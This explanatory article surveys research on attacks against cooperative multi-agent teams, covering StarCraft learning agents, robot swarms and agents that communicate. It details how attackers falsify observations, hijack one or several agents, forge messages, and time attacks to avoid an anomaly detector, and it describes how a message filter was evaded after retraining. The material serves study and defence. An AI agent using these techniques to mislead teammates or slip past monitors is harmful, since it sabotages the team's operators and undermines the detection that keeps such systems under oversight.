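# Adversaries in cooperative multi-agent systems: how teams are exploited, and whether adversarial pressure makes them stronger

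## What is a cooperative multi-agent system, and what does an adversary do to it?

A cooperative multi-agent system is a group of artificial agents that act in the same environment to achieve a shared goal. An agent is any program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a traffic light controller, a drone in a swarm, or a language model that edits code. Each agent usually has only part of the information, so the team's result depends on how well the agents' choices fit together. An adversary is anyone or anything that acts to worsen that result, from inside or outside the team. It might falsify a robot's sensor readings, forge a message between two programs, or take over a team member. Researchers study how much harm this interference does and whether it can make a team stronger.

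Most of this research concerns two kinds of team. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, engineers train several policies by trial and error on one reward the whole team shares. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to choose its action based on what it has observed. The other kind is a team of language-model agents, which work together by exchanging text. Each agent is a language model with a role, instructions and often tools.

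### Two teams

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) is a widely used test for trained teams, based on small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each unit on one side has its own agent, while the game's built-in scripted AI controls the opposing army. An agent observes the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of each unit within a radius of nine, so it can't tell a teammate outside that radius from a dead one. Units can shoot only within a radius of six. The scenarios include five marines against six and 27 against 30, and the team earns reward for damage, kills and winning. To beat a larger army, the units have to focus their fire, attacking one enemy together until it dies and then moving to the next, without firing more shots than they need to kill each one.

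The other case comes from programming. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, arranged language-model agents like the staff of a small software company. A product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document, an architect turns that document into a list of files and interfaces, a project manager hands out tasks, an engineer writes the code and a quality engineer tests it. The agents post their documents to a shared message pool, and each picks out those relevant to its role. The order of work is fixed. According to *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), the drawback is that each role works from the previous role's output instead of the task environment, so files accumulate where the architect's early design put them, even if the task needs them elsewhere.

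A more recent team had neither a fixed order nor a manager. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (early 2026), Carlini describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. It claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, merged its changes with the others', and then released the task. After nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the team had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, with some help from an existing compiler for one early step on ordinary PC processors. Coordination failed at one point without any adversary. The kernel was a single large job, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, until Carlini found a way to give each agent different files to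 debug. He used a set of tests to keep the team working toward its goal, and he stresses that they must be nearly perfect, since the agents will otherwise solve the wrong problem.

### The formal model

The usual mathematical description of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build it from eight components:

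$$(\mathcal{N},\ \mathcal{S},\ \mathcal{A},\ \mathcal{P},\ R,\ \mathcal{O},\ O,\ \gamma).$$

The agents in a battle form the set $\mathcal{N}$. At each step, the environment is in some state $s$ from the set $\mathcal{S}$, here the position and health of every unit on the map. The observation function $O$ gives agent $i$ a local observation from the set $\mathcal{O}$, the contents of its circle, rather than $s$ itself. The agent adds this to its history $\tau^i$ of past observations and actions and draws an action from its policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i)$. The agents' actions together form the joint action $\mathbf{a}$, an element of $\mathcal{A}$. The transition function $\mathcal{P}$ then gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and the joint action, which is what "Markov" means. The reward function $R$ gives every agent the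 same number $r_t$ as its reward.

The team's objective is to make the expected discounted sum of these rewards as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho_0}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0\right]\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the joint policy, $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor ($0 \le \gamma < 1$), which makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead is worth about 37 per cent of the same reward now. The problem is cooperative because the team members share one reward, but this makes it hard to work out how much each member contributed. When the total drops, we can't tell from the total alone which member caused it.

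Language-model teams partly fit the same framework. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) treats each agent's local context as its history and the messages it sends as part of its action. The programming teams above fit less well, because Hong and colleagues and Carlini shaped their agents' cooperation through prompts and tests and did not train the agents together on a common reward. These teams still share a goal, and one can still measure how much an attack lowers the result. But no one has optimised the team's $J$, which affects what "improvement" can mean.

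### Training together, acting apart

In a simulator, engineers can give the learning algorithm the full state and every agent's observations. Once deployed, each agent has only its own history. Centralised training with decentralised execution therefore uses the global view to train policies that need only local information to run.

The best-known method of this sort in the StarCraft tests is QMIX, which *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes in full. QMIX is a form of Q-learning, in which a network learns an action value $Q$, an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow an action. For a team, the relevant value is that of a joint action, $Q_{tot}$. This is hard to learn directly because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five units with ten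 actions each have 100,000 joint actions. Each agent could instead learn a value for its own actions and treat its teammates as part of the environment, but that environment keeps changing as the teammates learn, so learning is not guaranteed to converge.

An earlier method, value decomposition networks, made $Q_{tot}$ the sum of individual values $Q_i$. A sum is often too simple. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team earns 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Switching from A to B is worth 1 to the team when the other agent chooses A, and 7 when it chooses B. A sum would have to give the switch the same value in both cases.

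QMIX replaces the sum with a weaker requirement. The joint value may combine the individual values in any way, provided that raising one of them never lowers the total:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

This condition is called monotonicity, and it guarantees that if every agent picks the action with its own highest $Q_i$, the joint action also has the highest $Q_{tot}$. A mixing network combines the individual values into the total. Its weights cannot be negative, which enforces the condition, and other networks compute those weights from the full state. The mixing network is needed only during training, since each agent needs only its own values to act.

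Rashid and colleagues show the benefit of this extra freedom in a two-step game. One agent first chooses between a safe game that always gives a reward of 7 and the game just described. The summing method estimated the best outcome of the second game at about 6.5, when the true figure is 8, so it chose the safe game and received 7. QMIX learned the right values and received 8. But if the payoff when both agents choose A rises from 0 to 2, no monotonic mixture can represent the payoffs exactly, because each agent then does best by matching the other's choice. QMIX still finds the best joint action in this case. Monotonic mixtures have this limit wherever an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment.

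All this depends on the teammates doing their part. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that joint value networks learn under the assumption that every agent takes its best action, so their estimates of the team's reward become unreliable when one agent does not. Once the mixing network is gone, the basic design has no way to compare the agents' behaviour or exclude one of them. A marine trained beside reliable partners has had little practice with a partner that works against it.

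### Describing an attack

In security research, a threat model is the set of assumptions about an attacker. A useful threat model for a team specifies what the adversary controls, what it knows, how much it may do, and when it acts.

An adversary may control an agent's observations, its actions, the messages between agents, the data or rewards used in training, or a whole agent. In single-agent work, attacks on observations dominate. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most attacks perturb state information, which it defines to include observations, the environment and training data, and that relatively few target rewards or actions. A team gives an adversary more to attack, such as the communication between agents, which *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) examines. A hijacked agent is one whose actions or messages the adversary controls. In theoretical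 work, a Byzantine agent is one that may behave in any way, including the worst possible way, while a faulty agent makes errors whether or not anyone intends harm. An adversary can also act without belonging to the team or tampering with it. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attackers who place their own agents in a shared environment, where these agents take no direct part in the victims' task. In a programming team, test output is an observation, the architect's design document is a message, and someone who rewrites the engineer's instructions has hijacked an agent.

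What an adversary knows can matter as much as what it controls. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rank attacks by how much access they require. A white-box attacker has the policy's weights and can calculate which small change to an input will do most to steer the agent away from its best action. An attacker without the weights, but with records of what agents observed and did, can train a copy of the policy, calculate the change on the copy, and rely on it to fool the original too. An attacker with only the observations cannot train such a copy, so Andam and colleagues instead try to make the agents' observations inconsistent with each other. They train a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then look for small changes that make the prediction fail. In StarCraft,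 units would then disagree about which enemy is weakest and stop concentrating fire on one target. Their most restricted attacker cannot read anything and pushes the agents' inputs in mutually perpendicular directions.

A white-box attack assumes that the attacker has complete knowledge of the deployed policy, which Andam and colleagues call impractical. If such an attack succeeds, it is good evidence that a weakness exists but weaker evidence that an outsider could find it. If an attack by an uninformed adversary fails, that is little evidence that the system is safe against a better-informed one.

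The attack budget limits how much, how often or on how many agents the adversary may act. For numerical observations, the usual form is $\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means no entry in agent $i$'s observation may shift by more than $\epsilon$. The StarCraft tests scale each feature by its maximum, so a budget of 0.1 would let an adversary misreport a unit's health by up to a tenth of full health. For actions, Li and colleagues replace the policy $\pi$ with the mixture $\epsilon\hat{\pi} + (1-\epsilon)\pi$, where $\hat{\pi}$ is the disruptive policy and $\epsilon$ is the probability that the agent follows it. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 when the adversary disturbs every agent and 0.2 when it disturbs one. Results under different budgets are not directly comparable, and a number like $\epsilon$ does not carry over to text, where it is more natural to count altered messages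 or hijacked agents. Some attackers must also avoid detection. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an attack stealthy if it reduces the team's task reward by no more than a tolerated amount while increasing a separate measure of unsafe behaviour, so an operator who watches only the reward would see little sign of the attack.

An attack during training, known as poisoning, aims to make the team learn the wrong behaviour. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites work in which tampering with the reward signal led a Q-learning agent to adopt the policy the attacker wanted. An attack after deployment leaves the policies unchanged but feeds them bad inputs or overrides their actions. Access to training is often hard to get, so Andam and colleagues consider deployed systems more exposed.

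### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is how well a team performs during a disturbance, and resilience is how well it recovers afterwards. Papers on multi-agent learning often use the words interchangeably, but Li and colleagues distinguish them using the example of a city's power grid. A robust grid runs steadily through everyday sensor noise, voltage fluctuations and local swings in demand. An earthquake or a major short circuit may black out whole districts. In that case, robustness is the share of performance that survives the event, and resilience is the grid's ability to stabilise again and resume operation.

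Their formulas make the difference exact. Let $u$ be a disturbance drawn from a set $\mathcal{U}$. The outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages over disturbances and starting states, the inner one over the play that follows:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_0}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}[\,r_t \mid s_0\,]\Big],$$

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_u}\Big[\sum_{t \ge t_u} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r_t \mid s_u\,]\Big].$$

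In the formula for robustness, the team starts from a normal state and $u$ acts throughout, which is why $u$ appears in the subscript of $\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}$. In the formula for resilience, the disturbance has ended by time $t_u$ and left the team in a damaged state $s_u$, drawn from the distribution $\rho_u$. From there the policy runs undisturbed. Li and colleagues measure resilience by starting a new episode in the state where the disturbance left the team. Only robustness therefore covers the case of an agent that stays hijacked.

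A team can have either property without the other. A policy may perform the task well from many unusual starting positions but fail under constant noise, because small errors keep disrupting its fine control. Another policy may perform well under noise but fail from a position it rarely encountered in training.

Both formulas average over disturbances, whereas much of the work on robust learning is about the worst one. The difference is large when the adversary can choose the disturbance, because a team that copes with 99 out of 100 has a good average but will lose to anyone who finds the hundredth. Both formulas also measure total reward, so a weak team scores low even if an attack barely reduces its reward. Researchers therefore need to report clean performance, the result when nobody attacks, next to either figure.

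### Three claims about improvement

"Adversarial pressure improves the team" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The claim that adversarial pressure makes a team stronger can be about training. In adversarial training, an adversary interferes while the team learns, so that the team learns to succeed despite the interference. To test the claim, researchers can train one team under attack and another without, then expose both to the same disturbance in use. A higher $J^{\text{robust}}$ for the team trained under attack supports the claim. If its clean performance is lower than the other team's, whether the gain in robustness is worth the loss depends on how often attacks happen.

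A bolder claim is that a team does better while a disruptive member is present than it would without one. This cannot happen if the team already plays the best possible joint policy, at least when the disruptive member has no extra information, because by definition no other set of policies earns more. The claim can therefore hold only for teams that fall short of their best. Many teams do, especially teams of language-model agents that nobody has trained to work together. Testing the claim means comparing the same team on the same task with and without the disruption, and doesn't require a later attack.

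The third claim is that an attack reveals a fault, which people then repair. Lin and colleagues present their attack for this purpose and end by calling for defences. Carlini did something similar without an adversary when he watched for his agents' mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Any improvement in the team comes from the repair, not directly from the pressure. The repair then has to be tested against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the repair, because withstanding the original attack is not a serious test.

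## How much damage can one hostile or hijacked agent do to a trained team?

A policy trained with loyal teammates learns to handle the situations those teammates create. If one member starts to act against the team, the others face situations that rarely arose in training, and their networks may not choose sensible actions. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add that agents are poor at noticing such a member because methods such as QMIX ignore the implicit links between the agents' actions.

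A deviant agent deprives the team of its contribution and may also draw teammates into bad actions. In a battle of five marines against five, a marine that wanders off leaves four to fight, while one that also leads a teammate into enemy fire leaves three. Most experiments report only the total damage from both effects, so it is hard to tell how much of it required skill.

### The first attack on a cooperative team

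Research on these attacks starts with a 2020 study by Lin and colleagues, who knew of no earlier work on cooperative teams. All the later studies below cite it. Their team, trained with QMIX, had two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight up close, and it faced an identical army run by the game. The adversary could only falsify what one Stalker observed, so it had to work out which action by that Stalker would hurt the team most, and then which false observation would make the Stalker choose it.

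One could read the worst action off the Stalker's own Q-values, or off the joint value from the mixing network. Both are weak guides, because these networks learned from agents that were trying to win. Lin and colleagues trained a separate policy to find the action instead. The other four agents' policies are frozen, so from the adversary's side they are just part of the environment, and the task becomes ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning with the goal reversed:

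$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R_t(s_t, a^v_t, s_{t+1})\Big].$$

Here $a^v_t$ is the action of the victim, the Stalker, and $\theta$ are the parameters of the policy that picks it. For this step, the adversary needs to play with the team many times, but it doesn't need any agent's weights.

The next step does need the weights, because the adversary uses the gradients of the Stalker's network to decide which of the 96 numbers in its observation to change. Each number lies between −1 and 1. A standard method, which changes every number by the same small amount, worked badly, and the team still won 28.7% of its battles. This was because a single feature tends to move all the Q-values together. If the Stalker's health appears lower, for example, every action's value falls and the ranking hardly changes. Lin and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of features that, when altered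 together, raised the value of the wanted action and lowered the rest, and they took larger steps when small ones failed. They also trained the adversary to avoid target actions that the Stalker rated far below its preferred one, since those were harder to induce.

The team's average reward fell from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9% to 0% (a table in the same paper puts the starting rate at 99.8%). False observations reduced the reward by 10.62, almost as much as taking direct control of the Stalker, which reduced it by 10.65. In the replays, the Stalker left its team immediately, hid until the others were nearly dead, and then walked towards the enemy to be killed. It sometimes lured teammates along.

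The attack changed the observation by an average of 8.33, summed over all 96 features, but this sum doesn't show how far any one feature moved. When Lin and colleagues fixed the step size at 0.1, the team still won more than 80% of its battles against the optimised attack.

When the Stalker picked its actions at random, the team won only 3.4% of battles and its reward fell to 11.10. That is a loss of 8.90 points, about 84% of the 10.65 lost under the most damaging policy that Lin and colleagues found. The armies were evenly matched, so losing one unit in five decided nearly every battle, and the collapse in the win rate is mostly evidence that this team could not spare a member. The optimised policy added about 1.7 points to the loss, but Lin and colleagues report no battles with the Stalker removed, which would be the natural control.

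### Misleading teammates with real actions

Liu and colleagues leave every observation genuine and take over one agent's actions. Their reasoning is that a pedestrian can't make a building disappear from a car's camera, but can step into the road. The car then sees a true scene that someone has arranged to confuse it. They measure the confusion as the gap between how the teammates respond to the agent's normal action $a^m_t$ and how they respond to a hostile one $\hat{a}^m_t$:

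$$\max \sum_{t} D_{KL}\Big(p(a^{-m}_t \mid a^m_t, s_t)\ \Big\|\ p(a^{-m}_t \mid \hat{a}^m_t, s_t)\Big).$$

Here $a^{-m}$ denotes the actions of all agents except the compromised agent $m$, and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A large value means that the hostile action has pushed the teammates far from their usual behaviour, although that change can be harmless.

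Liu and colleagues compared four ways of using the agent:

- A randomly timed attack replaces its action at random moments.
- A strategically timed attack waits for moments when the agent strongly prefers one action, on the theory that the choice matters most then.
- A counterfactual attack learns actions that maximise the divergence above.
- A zero-sum attack learns to minimise the team's reward, much as Lin and colleagues did.

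Each attack was run both with and without full access to the policies, the reward function and the environment's dynamics. Without full access, the adversary infers a reward function from the agents' observed behaviour and trains networks to imitate the teammates. In both cases, it can override the compromised agent's actions.

The tests covered three environments. In cooperative navigation, three agents try to cover three landmarks. In physical deception, two agents try to reach a target landmark without revealing to an opponent which of two landmarks it is. The third environment was a StarCraft battle between two groups of three marines. QMIX trained the marines, and MADDPG trained the agents in the other two environments. MADDPG gives each agent its own policy and trains it with a critic, a network that receives every agent's observations and actions. When the adversary interfered at every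 step, the strategically timed attack reduced team reward by about 33% in navigation, 85% to 87% in deception, and 84% to 90% in StarCraft. The two ends of each range come from the two levels of access, and in StarCraft the attack with less access did more harm (89.6% against 84%).

Random behaviour was again almost as destructive as the other strategies. At full attack rate, every strategy, including the random one, cut the StarCraft win rate from 95.5% to zero. In navigation, the average number of occupied landmarks fell from 1.61 to 0.50 under random actions and to 0.49 under the counterfactual attack.

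Planned attacks did more harm than random actions when the adversary could act only some of the time. With full access and interference in a quarter of the steps, random actions left 1.31 landmarks occupied and the counterfactual attack left 1.01. In StarCraft, the win rates were 32% under random actions and 18% under strategic timing. The results for restricted access are less consistent. At the same attack rate, the zero-sum attack did less harm than random actions, leaving the marines with a win rate of 52.8% rather than 47.5%. I would not draw strong conclusions from small differences between these attacks.

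The replays are better evidence that one agent can mislead another. In one navigation episode, the compromised agent left its landmark just before a teammate reached a different one. The teammate then stopped between the two empty landmarks and stayed there until the episode ended. The team therefore lost the teammate's work as well as the compromised agent's.

### Steering each teammate towards a chosen mistake

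Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI) is an attack designed to produce that second kind of harm. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) assume that the attacker controls one agent's actions but cannot choose which agent, see the victims' weights or alter their observations. The attacker can see the full state of the environment while training in a simulator, but only its own agent's observations once deployed.

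The attacker first needs some measure of its influence. An obvious candidate is mutual information, which is how much knowing the attacker's action $a^\alpha_t$ reduces uncertainty about victim $i$'s next action:

$$I = H(a^i_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}^\nu_t) - H(a^i_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^\alpha_t, \mathbf{a}^\nu_t).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\mathbf{a}^\nu_t$ are the victims' current actions. The last term is a problem because the victims' policies are frozen while the attacker's is still learning. The easiest way for the attacker to raise $I$ is therefore to fit its own actions to what the victims were going to do anyway, which doesn't change their behaviour. Li and colleagues drop that term and keep the first, which rewards the attacker for making a victim's next action less certain.

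An uncertain teammate may still do the right thing, however, so they replace uncertainty with a specific target. A second learning agent, which they call the targeted adversarial oracle, sees the full state and proposes a harmful action for each victim. It learns by trial and error which combination of actions hurts the team most in the long run. A prediction network estimates how likely each victim is to take its proposed action, and the attacker earns extra reward as the predictions move towards the targets:

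$$r^{AMI}_t = r^\alpha_t - \lambda \sum_i \lVert \hat{p}_i - \mathbf{1}_i \rVert_1.$$

In this version, which is for games with a fixed list of actions, $r^\alpha_t$ is the attacker's ordinary reward for harming the team, $\hat{p}_i$ is the predicted distribution over victim $i$'s actions, $\mathbf{1}_i$ puts all the probability on the target action, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the bonus. If a victim has a 70% chance of taking the target action, the distance is 0.6. At 90% it is 0.2, so the penalty shrinks. The attacker uses the oracle only during training, and by deployment it has learned to steer its teammates without that help.

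Li and colleagues tried AMI on six StarCraft maps and six tasks in which separate agents control the joints of a simulated robot. In 10 of the 12, AMI beat four earlier attacks that they had adapted to the same setting. On a map with ten marines against eleven, the hostile marine split its team into groups that reached the enemy at different times. The early arrivals fought alone and died, and the survivors scattered their shots across several targets, losing the focused fire that marines depend on in an uneven battle.

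In the same study, Li and colleagues also tested the attack on ten real e-puck2 robots, small wheeled machines that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. One of the ten became the attacker. Over ten runs of each method, AMI scored 5.43 points higher than the best rival on a measure based on the distances between robots, a statistically significant difference. Under the rival attacks, the hostile robot drove away and the others gathered as usual. With AMI, one victim followed the attacker and gathered with it instead of with the majority. This shows that influence learned in a simulator can carry over to physical machines, but most of the swarm still gathered as planned. Losing a member or two does less harm to robots that need only to meet than to an army fighting an equal enemy.

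### Attacks that need less access

Lin and colleagues needed the victim's weights to falsify its observations, but *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, AdapAM, that doesn't. AdapAM trains copies of the agents on records of the team's play and uses them to calculate the false observations. At every step, it chooses a victim and then an action to induce, because the most important member of a team changes with the situation. Across eight environments, it did as well as or better than four other attacks in nearly all settings, with the smallest perturbations.

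Chen and colleagues' attacker learns from the team's reward, uses the environment's state to choose its victim, and may control the agents' actions while it trains. The setting is therefore less strict than their term for it, "strict black-box," suggests. A comparison table by Andam and colleagues lists the method as needing observations, actions, rewards and the environment.

Andam and colleagues study attackers that need much less access. One reads observations and tries to make them inconsistent with each other, and the other injects perturbations without reading anything. They tested both on 22 tasks: ten in which agents collect food on a grid, six in a simulated warehouse, and six StarCraft battles with teams of up to 27 agents. They compared these attacks with a white-box attack, an attack on an imitated policy, and the most harmful of several kinds of random noise.

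The first attack could be prepared with observations from 1,000 steps of play, and collecting up to 100,000 did not reliably improve it. In StarCraft, it often did more damage than the imitation attack, and on two maps it came close to the white-box attack. The attack without any reading ability was more uneven. It consistently beat random noise in the food and warehouse tasks, but was hardly better than noise on three of the six StarCraft maps.

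Some of the damage was delay. With a budget of 0.2, the attack that reads observations made one cooperative food task take 139% longer. The largest increase in any task was 286%, at a budget of 0.75. A few tasks finished slightly sooner than normal at low budgets. Andam and colleagues argue that operators should track completion time, because a fleet that eventually finishes its work may still waste a lot of energy.

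These attacks require less knowledge, but that advantage is partly offset by their need for access to more agents. They normally alter every agent's observations, and the one that reads observations stayed strong when it targeted at least half the team. They do not show that an attacker without inside knowledge could cause the same harm through a single agent.

### Several attackers working together

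An adversary that controls several agents can also coordinate them. In *CAMA*, Niu, Fan and colleagues (2026) placed two, three or four hostile agents in StarCraft teams on four maps. The loyal agents followed frozen policies trained with MAPPO, a widely used method that adjusts policies in small steps. In the simplest version of the attack, the hostile agents pool their observations and attack constantly. In another, they behave normally until an attack is worthwhile according to a learned estimate. In the most elaborate version, each hostile agent decides for itself when to attack, and those not attacking play normally and share what they see.

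Attackers that pool their observations should be compared with the same number of hostile agents that share nothing, so Niu and colleagues adapted AMI and four other attacks to provide that baseline. Pooling raised the attackers' reward above the best of these by between 0.07% and about 6.5%, with the smallest gains on the two simpler maps. In theory, extra information can't make the best possible attack worse, but here it improved the learned attack only slightly.

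The number of attackers made a much bigger difference. On a map with eight marines a side, the pooled attack's reward rose about 25%, from 13.68 with two hostile agents to 17.07 with four. Uncoordinated attackers usually did better in larger numbers too, though on one map AMI did worse with four than with three, perhaps because its agents interfered with each other.

Selective attacks were usually harder to detect. Niu and colleagues ran a detector that flags agents whose actions look abnormal and counted its alarms per time step. With three hostile agents among the eight marines, the least conspicuous of the older attacks raised 1.45 alarms per step, while the most elaborate collusion raised 0.96. The collusion was also less effective, earning about 10% less reward than the older attack.

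### Which attacks could work outside a simulator?

"Black-box" usually means that the attacker lacks the weights, but the attacker can still have a good deal of access, as the requirements of the six studies show.

| Study | Access while preparing | Access during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Repeated play with the frozen team; the victim's weights | Alters one agent's observations |
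| Liu and colleagues | The policies and environment model, or records of states and actions | Overrides one agent's actions |
| Li and colleagues (AMI) | Simulated play with the frozen team; the full state | Controls one agent, using its own observations |
| Chen and colleagues | Observation and action records; rewards; control of actions | Sees the state; alters one agent's observations at a time |
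| Andam and colleagues | Observations from about 1,000 steps, or nothing | Alters the observations of many or all agents |
| Niu and colleagues | Simulated play with the frozen team | Controls two to four agents, which may share observations |

The most easily overlooked requirement is practice against the victims. AMI's attacker doesn't need to see inside the victims' networks, but it has to observe how they respond over many simulated games. An outsider could do this with a published policy or a product that anyone can buy and test. To attack a private system, the outsider would first have to build an imitation of it, and any errors would weaken the attack. Liu and colleagues suspect that such errors accumulated in their counterfactual attack, because the imitated teammates had never been in the states that the attack created.

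Altering observations is a separate problem. Andam and colleagues compare their two settings to intercepting a data link and to feeding false signals to a sensor such as GPS, but they do not specify how the adversary gains this access. Both kinds of attack occur in practice, but false GPS signals change a reported position, whereas the attacks studied here make small, precise changes to dozens of inputs at every step. An attacker who can rewrite all of a team's inputs could also blank them, so the small changes matter mainly to one who wants to stay unnoticed.

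It is easier to imagine an attacker controlling one member. Li and colleagues give the examples of a worker that legitimately joins a shared computing cluster and a driver who uses their own car to influence the vehicles around it. None of these attacks requires the team to exchange messages, so teams whose agents don't communicate are also vulnerable. If the adversary doesn't mind being noticed, it may need no training. In the StarCraft tests, random teammates came close to doing as much damage as the most damaging learned attack, and they needed no weights, records or simulator.

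That makes the crude attack the most plausible against a small team that needs every member. Learned attacks matter more when the adversary can act only occasionally, has to avoid a detector, or faces a team large enough to cope with the loss of one agent. The Wolfpack attack, for example, targets one agent and then the teammates that come to its aid. Of these six studies, only the robot experiment was run outside a simulator, and its best attack drew away a single follower.

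## Can an adversary exploit the messages and shared learning that a team depends on?

The attacks described so far falsify an agent's observations or take over its actions. In many teams, agents also send each other messages while they work, and in some they train by exchanging estimates of how well the team is doing. Agents communicate because each lacks information that the others have, so a receiver often can't check what it receives.

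### How a false message misleads its receiver

An agent that communicates has one policy for its actions and another for its messages. The messages are usually lists of numbers whose meaning the agents developed together in training. A communication protocol combines the messages and delivers the result to each agent. The agent's network then uses this result and the agent's own observations to estimate the value of each action. To mislead the agent, an attacker only has to change which action has the highest estimated value. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that values three actions at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.76 and should choose the second. If a false message raises the third value to 0.93, the agent chooses the third action instead.

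Xue and colleagues trained an attacker to do this. It controls one agent's messages but leaves its actions alone, so the agent still appears loyal. A network takes in what that agent has observed and received, together with its honest message $m^{out}$, and produces a disturbance that turns it into the false message $m^{adv}$. In simplified form, the attacker maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert m^{out} - m^{adv} \rVert^2\big].$$

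The first term rewards the attacker for lowering the team's reward, and the second penalises it for straying far from the honest message, with $\alpha$ setting the strength of the penalty. The attacker has to train with the team but doesn't need its teammates' weights.

The tests covered three well-known methods of trained communication. Three predators using CommNet hunted six prey on a small grid, where a catch required at least two of them to close in together. The attack lowered their total reward by 40%, or by 33% in a version that penalised failed catches. Cars using TarMAC had to cross a junction without colliding, and the attack cut their success rate from 99.9% to 87.2% on an easy map. On a harder map the rate fell from 94.9% to 88.8%, but the margin of error was more than seven points, so the second drop is not firm evidence. The attack also sharply lowered the win rate in StarCraft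 battles for agents using NDQ, which trains them to keep their messages short.

Before training, the attacker's messages were close to random noise and hardly affected the CommNet team. A predator that sends random messages still hunts, and its teammates can still see nearby prey. In small StarCraft battles, by contrast, random actions did almost as much damage as trained attacks. An adversary that controls only messages therefore seems to need more skill than one that controls a whole agent.

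### Choosing the victim and the message

In a larger team, each agent may receive many messages, and an attacker that wants to stay unnoticed can alter only a few. Earlier attacks mostly picked those few arbitrarily. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, the attacker alters messages on their way to a single victim and uses gradients to choose them. A gradient measures how much the attacker's objective would change if one number in the victim's input changed slightly. Each message gets a score, which is the sum of these sensitivities over all the numbers in it:

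$$P(o_i, j) = \sum_k \big|J^m(o_i, j)_k\big|.$$

Here $o_i$ is everything agent $i$ receives, $j$ is the sender, and $J^m(o_i,j)_k$ is the gradient for the $k$-th number in $j$'s message. The attacker targets the agent whose top-scoring messages have the largest combined score, and alters those messages only when that combined score passes a threshold. The attack requires access to the agents' weights and observations, so the results describe a worst case.

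The attacker also needs an objective, which is usually to make the victim do anything except what it would have done. But the new action may be just as good, as when a car passes an obstacle on the left instead of the right. One alternative is to steer the victim towards the action it rates lowest, which does more harm but is harder to achieve. Another gives every action some weight, with more weight on the worse ones.

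The study compared this attack with older ones in 30 scenarios involving navigation, pursuit and traffic. It was the most damaging in half of them. It did 42% better on average than the alternatives in those scenarios, but that figure excludes the ones where it did not come first. A more robust result is that ranking messages by gradient did at least as well as choosing them at random in almost every scenario.

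Some teams scored higher under attack than without it. The study attributes this to the teams being less well trained than the attack assumes. If an agent misjudges how good its actions are, pushing it away from the one it rates highest can help. This is a small piece of evidence that disruption can improve a team that performs below its potential.

### Detecting and reconstructing false messages

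Xue and colleagues' defence, R-MACRL, starts with a filter inside the communication protocol. A detector estimates the probability that each message is malicious and uses it to flag suspicious ones. A second network, the reconstructor, replaces each flagged message with an estimate of the original. The estimate doesn't have to be exact. In the example with three actions, the filter lowers the third action's value from 0.93 to 0.85, so the agent goes back to choosing the second action, which it values at 0.9.

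To train the filter, Xue and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and rewarded the filter for the team's results. They also labelled the false messages and supplied the honest versions, which they had only because they staged the attack themselves. The reconstructor was also trained on honest messages and learned to leave them unchanged, so a false alarm does little harm. With the filter in place, the CommNet team recovered nearly all its lost reward, and the cars' success rate rose to 96.4% on the easy map. When Xue and colleagues disabled either the detector or the reconstructor, the teams recovered poorly.

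They then froze the filter and trained the attacker against it. The CommNet team's reward fell again, by about 30% in one task and 20% in the other. The filter had learned to stop one particular attacker, which needed only modest retraining to evade it.

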